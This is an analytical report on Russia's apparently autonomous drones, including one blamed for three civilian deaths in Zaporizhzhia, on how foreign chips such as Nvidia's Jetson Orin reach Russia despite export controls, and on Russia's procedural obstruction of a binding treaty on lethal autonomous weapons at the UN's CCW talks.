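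The examiners reached their conclusion because the drones had cameras but no antennas, none of the group was transmitting radio signals, and they carried Jetson Orin computers. The data on the computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could also see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone used to keep to its route, and code that showed what kinds of object it would attack.

The code is the most important evidence because it would show that the drone was looking for a type of object, but the public has only the word of Ukrainian officials for this. The hardware is weaker evidence, since a drone that flew to fixed coordinates could also do without an antenna and use a camera and a Jetson to find its way. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that the Nvidia computer "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but her own institute's warning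 about components applies here too.

Times reporters saw wreckage from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, points out that the photographs did not show the remains of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine has an interest in the story because it is a party to the war and wants tighter controls on chips. Still, the officials' account is probably right, since it fits the physical evidence and the officials had warned about these drones before anyone died. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any Russian response.

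If so, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, though a narrow one, whether or not it meets Russia's own legal definition. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". People chose the place and the type of object, and the software only had to pick one out. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) said that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war. But in this case people had already made the most important legal decision, to attack a petrol station in a city.

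It is also unclear how far autonomy caused the deaths. The drone killed three people because it hit a wall, which a human pilot might also have hit. If it had worked as intended, it would have exploded among propane tanks, possibly with worse results. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has also tried the drones against fuel pumps and military recruitment centres, but nobody has explained the choice of targets. Russia may have chosen the tanks and pumps because they stay still and look much the same everywhere, which makes them an easy test for recognition software.

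Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her institute had previously written of civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" can include the wounded. Semafor wrote that these were believed to be the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. That is much harder to know, because V2Us had been attacking for over a year and a drone without a link sends back no record of whom it hit.

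Ukraine may have done something similar earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a test two years before in which ten autonomous drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The claim comes from a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

### Foreign chips and export controls

Russia has difficulty making advanced processors, but its drones still contain them. CSIS searched Ukraine's public database of parts from captured and destroyed Russian weapons and found 705 drone parts that could support AI, consisting of processors, memory chips and sensors. American companies made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory chips. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the parts.

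China matters much more as a route than as a manufacturer. According to Ukrainian authorities cited by The Insider, about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The two figures are compatible because one is based on who made the parts and the other on how they reached Russia.

The Jetson Orin is particularly hard to control. It costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia describes it as a product for students, developers and startups. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers sell it widely, and the company says it cannot track every unit. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. Its markings showed that it was made in March 2025, three years after the West sharply tightened export restrictions.

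Sanctions on the drone makers have not stopped production either. The United States imposed them on ZALA Aero in November 2023, and Russia was still launching hundreds of Lancets a month almost two years later. Suppliers may not know where their products end up. The Czech company that made the Lancet's electric motor, a type popular with model-aircraft hobbyists, said it had stopped selling to Russia in 2022. In some pictures of Lancet wreckage, tape covers the company's logo.

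Faragasso recommends that manufacturers sell critical parts directly instead of through distributors, check who will use them, and stop exporting some of them to China. These measures would probably raise Russia's costs and cause delays, but they would also burden a great many legitimate customers. They would have to be very tight to work, because each drone needs only one such computer.

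## Why has Russia opposed a binding treaty, and how has it prevented one?

Export controls can at best slow the supply of parts for autonomous weapons. Many governments want a treaty that restricts the weapons themselves, and since 2014 they have discussed one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Russia has opposed binding rules throughout, as have other military powers, but Russia has been the most willing to stop the meetings.

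### Why one country can stop a decision

The CCW works through five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Supporters of a treaty want a sixth on lethal autonomous weapons systems, known in the UN talks as LAWS. The new protocol would bind only the countries that joined it.

After informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group can only make recommendations. The parties decide what to do with them at annual meetings and at review conferences, which they hold about every five years. They also write the group's mandate, which sets out what it may work on.

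Every decision in the CCW needs consensus, meaning that no party objects. A single country can therefore block a mandate, insist on deleting a paragraph from a report, or prevent the debate from starting by not agreeing to the agenda. In many other forums, a majority could outvote that country, at least on procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, points out that this is not possible in the CCW. Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty.

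### Russia's arguments and the replies

Russia set out its position in a statement for the expert group's first meeting in November 2017, two months after Putin's open lesson. In the statement, quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, Russia called the lack of working examples of LAWS "the main problem in the discussion" and saw no grounds for preventive bans. It also warned that restrictions could hold back civilian research, which uses the same technology. Paul Scharre, an American specialist in autonomous weapons, found the position incongruous because Russian arms companies were already claiming to develop such weapons.

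The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) shifted the emphasis to the lack of an agreed definition. Russia has set conditions that make a definition hard to find, though it is reasonable to want one before writing a law. It wants wording that covers future weapons, makes sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and does not rest on a weapon's functions alone. Russia was not the only reason for the slow start. Several participants in the 2017 meeting blamed its Indian chairman, Amandeep Singh Gil, for steering delegates who had come to discuss definitions into a general conversation about AI.

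The argument that LAWS do not exist is harder to defend now that Russia has probably used autonomous drones itself. Yet in September 2026 a Russian diplomat told a preparatory meeting that his country's position "remains unchanged", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This suggests that the absence of such weapons was not the real obstacle in 2017.

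Russia's main legal argument is that existing law is sufficient. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia concluded that this law does not need adapting and opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. It says it reviews the legality of its new weapons, as a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, but it rejects a common procedure for these reviews. In 2024 it added that states have no duty to publish the results.

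Critics agree that humanitarian law applies, but think it leaves too much open. Austria has warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The main conclusion of the expert group's 2023 report, for example, was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, rightly called this circular, since it forbids only what the law already forbids and doesn't help states tell which weapons those are.

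Russia also argues that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that LAWS can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". The claim about mental and physical state is plausible, because software does not get tired or frightened, but the claim about ethical attitudes is odd, because a soldier's conscience may prevent an unlawful attack.

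The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) compares this argument with events in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. People still make the final decision to attack with most of these drones, so the figures are weaker evidence against autonomy than they may seem. But they do suggest that better aim protects civilians only when the attacker wants to spare them. The article describes Russian operators hunting civilians with drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which leave a person in control until impact.

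Russia agrees that people must keep control of autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose the form of that control. It rejects "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters use, as political and unrelated to law. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could set criteria for how much control is enough. Such criteria are hard to set, but without a shared minimum each government can declare its own practice adequate.

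Russia objects less to the limits that control involves than to an international duty to apply them. Besides the operator's power to intervene, it accepts limits on an attack's targets, duration and area, and the 2023 expert report listed much the same limits for states to impose "where necessary". Russia also holds the official who orders an attack responsible.

### Which drones would Russia's definition cover?

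In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a LAWS as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". This definition excludes any weapon that involves an operator, as well as all ordnance, which usually means bombs, shells, missiles and other munitions.

The Lancet and the standard Molniya fail the definition's first condition because their operators choose the targets. Both destroy themselves when they attack, so Russia could also call them ordnance.

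The V2U is a harder case because nobody can send orders to the versions without a modem, so they may well meet the first condition. The autonomous Molniya, which Ukrainian officials blame for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, may well meet it too, although Russia could argue that people were involved because they programmed the route and the kind of target.

Whether the definition covers these two drones depends mostly on the word "ordnance", which the submission does not define. Each drone is a small aircraft with a warhead that explodes on impact. If the whole aircraft counts as ordnance, the definition excludes it, however autonomous its software is. If only the warhead counts and the aircraft is its carrier, the definition could cover both drones. The first reading seems more natural for a loitering munition, but it would oddly exclude a drone that found a truck by itself and crashed into it,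 while a drone that used the same software to find the truck, bomb it and fly home could be a LAWS.

Russia's 2018 paper would have kept all of these drones out of the talks. In it, Russia opposed any discussion of unmanned aircraft, arguing that they were existing, highly autonomous systems and that existing systems should not count as LAWS. The paper also gave the Defence Ministry's working definition of an "autonomous weapons system", which excluded munitions but included equipment "under remote control by an operator". Read literally, this definition would include the remotely operated Uran-9 and probably exclude the V2U.

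The exclusion matters in practice because a V2U without a radio link would struggle to meet the standards Russia proposes for LAWS. Russia's 2024 submission recommended that an operator continuously monitor the weapon and be able to end the mission in an emergency. People can limit the drone's target types and area before launch, but without a radio link they cannot switch it off in flight.

The expert group defined LAWS differently. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In September 2026 the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the final definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, he also said that the definition includes systems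 that pick objects from within a class of targets.

On that reading, a drone that searches for propane tanks would be a LAWS even though people chose to attack the petrol station. The Lancet might be one too, whether or not operators use its autonomous mode, if its software can choose targets as its manufacturer claims. But the wording is not legally binding, so Russia could accept it without taking on any new restriction.

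### Disputes over who may speak

Much of Russia's obstruction has been procedural, and the disputes grew sharper after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022, weeks after the invasion, its delegation showed little willingness to let the expert group make progress. The European Union, which attends CCW meetings as an observer, has since often used its speaking time to condemn the war. Russia has responded by trying to restrict observers, who also include campaign groups and the Red Cross.

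Moyes reported that on 19 May 2023, the last scheduled day of that year's expert talks, the group sent observer states, international organisations and campaigners out of the room at Russia's insistence. At the annual meeting that November, the parties spent almost the whole first day on the rules of procedure.

The same dispute arose in November 2024, and this time the states never agreed. Russia would confirm the rules only if each non-governmental organisation spoke once, informally, after the states had finished all their substantive business, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) lists Austria, Germany, Japan, Peru, Ukraine and the United States among the countries that refused these conditions. Austria noted that delegates could already raise a point of order if an observer's remarks became too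 political. After hours of closed consultations, the meeting went ahead informally.

Supporters of new rules had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states but need only a majority. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It adopted another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and a third in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia voted against all three. India also voted against the 2023 resolution, and the United States and Israel voted against the 2025 one.

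In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia said the resolution was an attempt to undermine the expert group by starting parallel talks in New York. It called the CCW "the only optimal" platform. One week later, it refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting. These positions are consistent if Russia values the CCW partly because it can block decisions there. At the meeting, Brazil warned that the CCW's advantages should not become an excuse for "indefinite delays".

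### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By August 2026 more than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. These included 66 CCW parties, which is just over half of all parties and would be enough to win a vote if the CCW held votes.

The expert group first had to finish its report. During its last session, which ended on 4 September, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, two diplomatic sources told Reuters. Disputed passages included the word "lethality" and a section on human judgement and control. The United States formally asked at least six governments for support. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months and the United States now wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia,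 India and Turkey took the same view.

The group adopted a report by consensus. It covers the definition of LAWS, the need for human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Turkey stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate under which the group would remain a forum for discussion.

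The review conference in November had to decide on negotiations, but it nearly failed to start. In the week before it, two CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas because Russia again demanded restrictions on observers. On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The United States had objected to Russia's conditions at the earlier meetings, although both countries opposed the treaty.

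Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Early in the week a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed behind closed doors:

- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
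- On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- During the night, this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

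Russia reportedly objected to both parts of the 2:00 version, and the head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. These details come from a writer whose employer wants a treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, confirms that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

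The change of verb mattered because "negotiate" would have committed the parties to bargaining over an agreement. They had already used "elaborate" in their 2021 mandate, when they asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In the 2023 mandate they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and in the latest one they ask for an instrument, so the stated goal has become more concrete. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". But the parties have still not settled whether the instrument will be binding, and any of them can block it.

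Russia's refusal was enough to prevent a negotiating mandate, but states might not have agreed on one even if Russia had consented. The United States also opposed binding rules, and in September Lex International had named Russia, the United States, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, as reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China was somewhere in between, and in 2024 it supported negotiating a "concise" legal instrument once states agreed on the defining characteristics of LAWS.

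Some supporters now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Russia could not veto a treaty made that way, but it could decline to join.

### Explanations of Russia's position

Russia could also have stayed out of a CCW protocol. The simplest explanation for its determination to prevent one is that it wants military freedom of action. Autonomy could keep drones working when jamming cuts their radio links, and Russian arms makers want to sell autonomous weapons. Even if Russia didn't join a treaty, other countries could use it as a standard for judging Russia.

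Trailing the United States and China in AI could give Russia a reason to favour limits on them, but it would benefit only if it trusted them to comply. A ban could also deprive Russia of a kind of AI it can afford, since a cheap drone with an imported computer does not require a world-class AI industry.

Other scholars explain Russia's opposition by its identity as a great power. They argue that its leaders want a world with several centres of power, in which the others treat Russia as an equal and settle nothing important without it. This helps explain why Russia prefers the CCW, where nothing passes without its consent, to the General Assembly, where it has one vote among 193. It explains less well why Russia has used its influence in the CCW to prevent a treaty instead of shaping one to its liking.

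Distrust of Western-led rules is a related motive. In its papers, Russia repeatedly warns against dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" based on certain states' political preferences. In 2017 Bendett linked Russia's stance to its emphasis on sovereignty and its opposition to a world led by the United States. Such distrust is consistent with the quarrel with the European Union over speaking rights, but it explains the treaty dispute poorly, since Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the African Group have all supported binding rules and the United States has resisted them.

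The desire for military freedom of action therefore best explains why Russia opposes a treaty. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey have also resisted one, and they do not share Russia's view of itself or its quarrel with the West. Concern for status and distrust better explain Russia's methods, especially its willingness to halt whole meetings over who may speak, a tactic that even the United States opposed.
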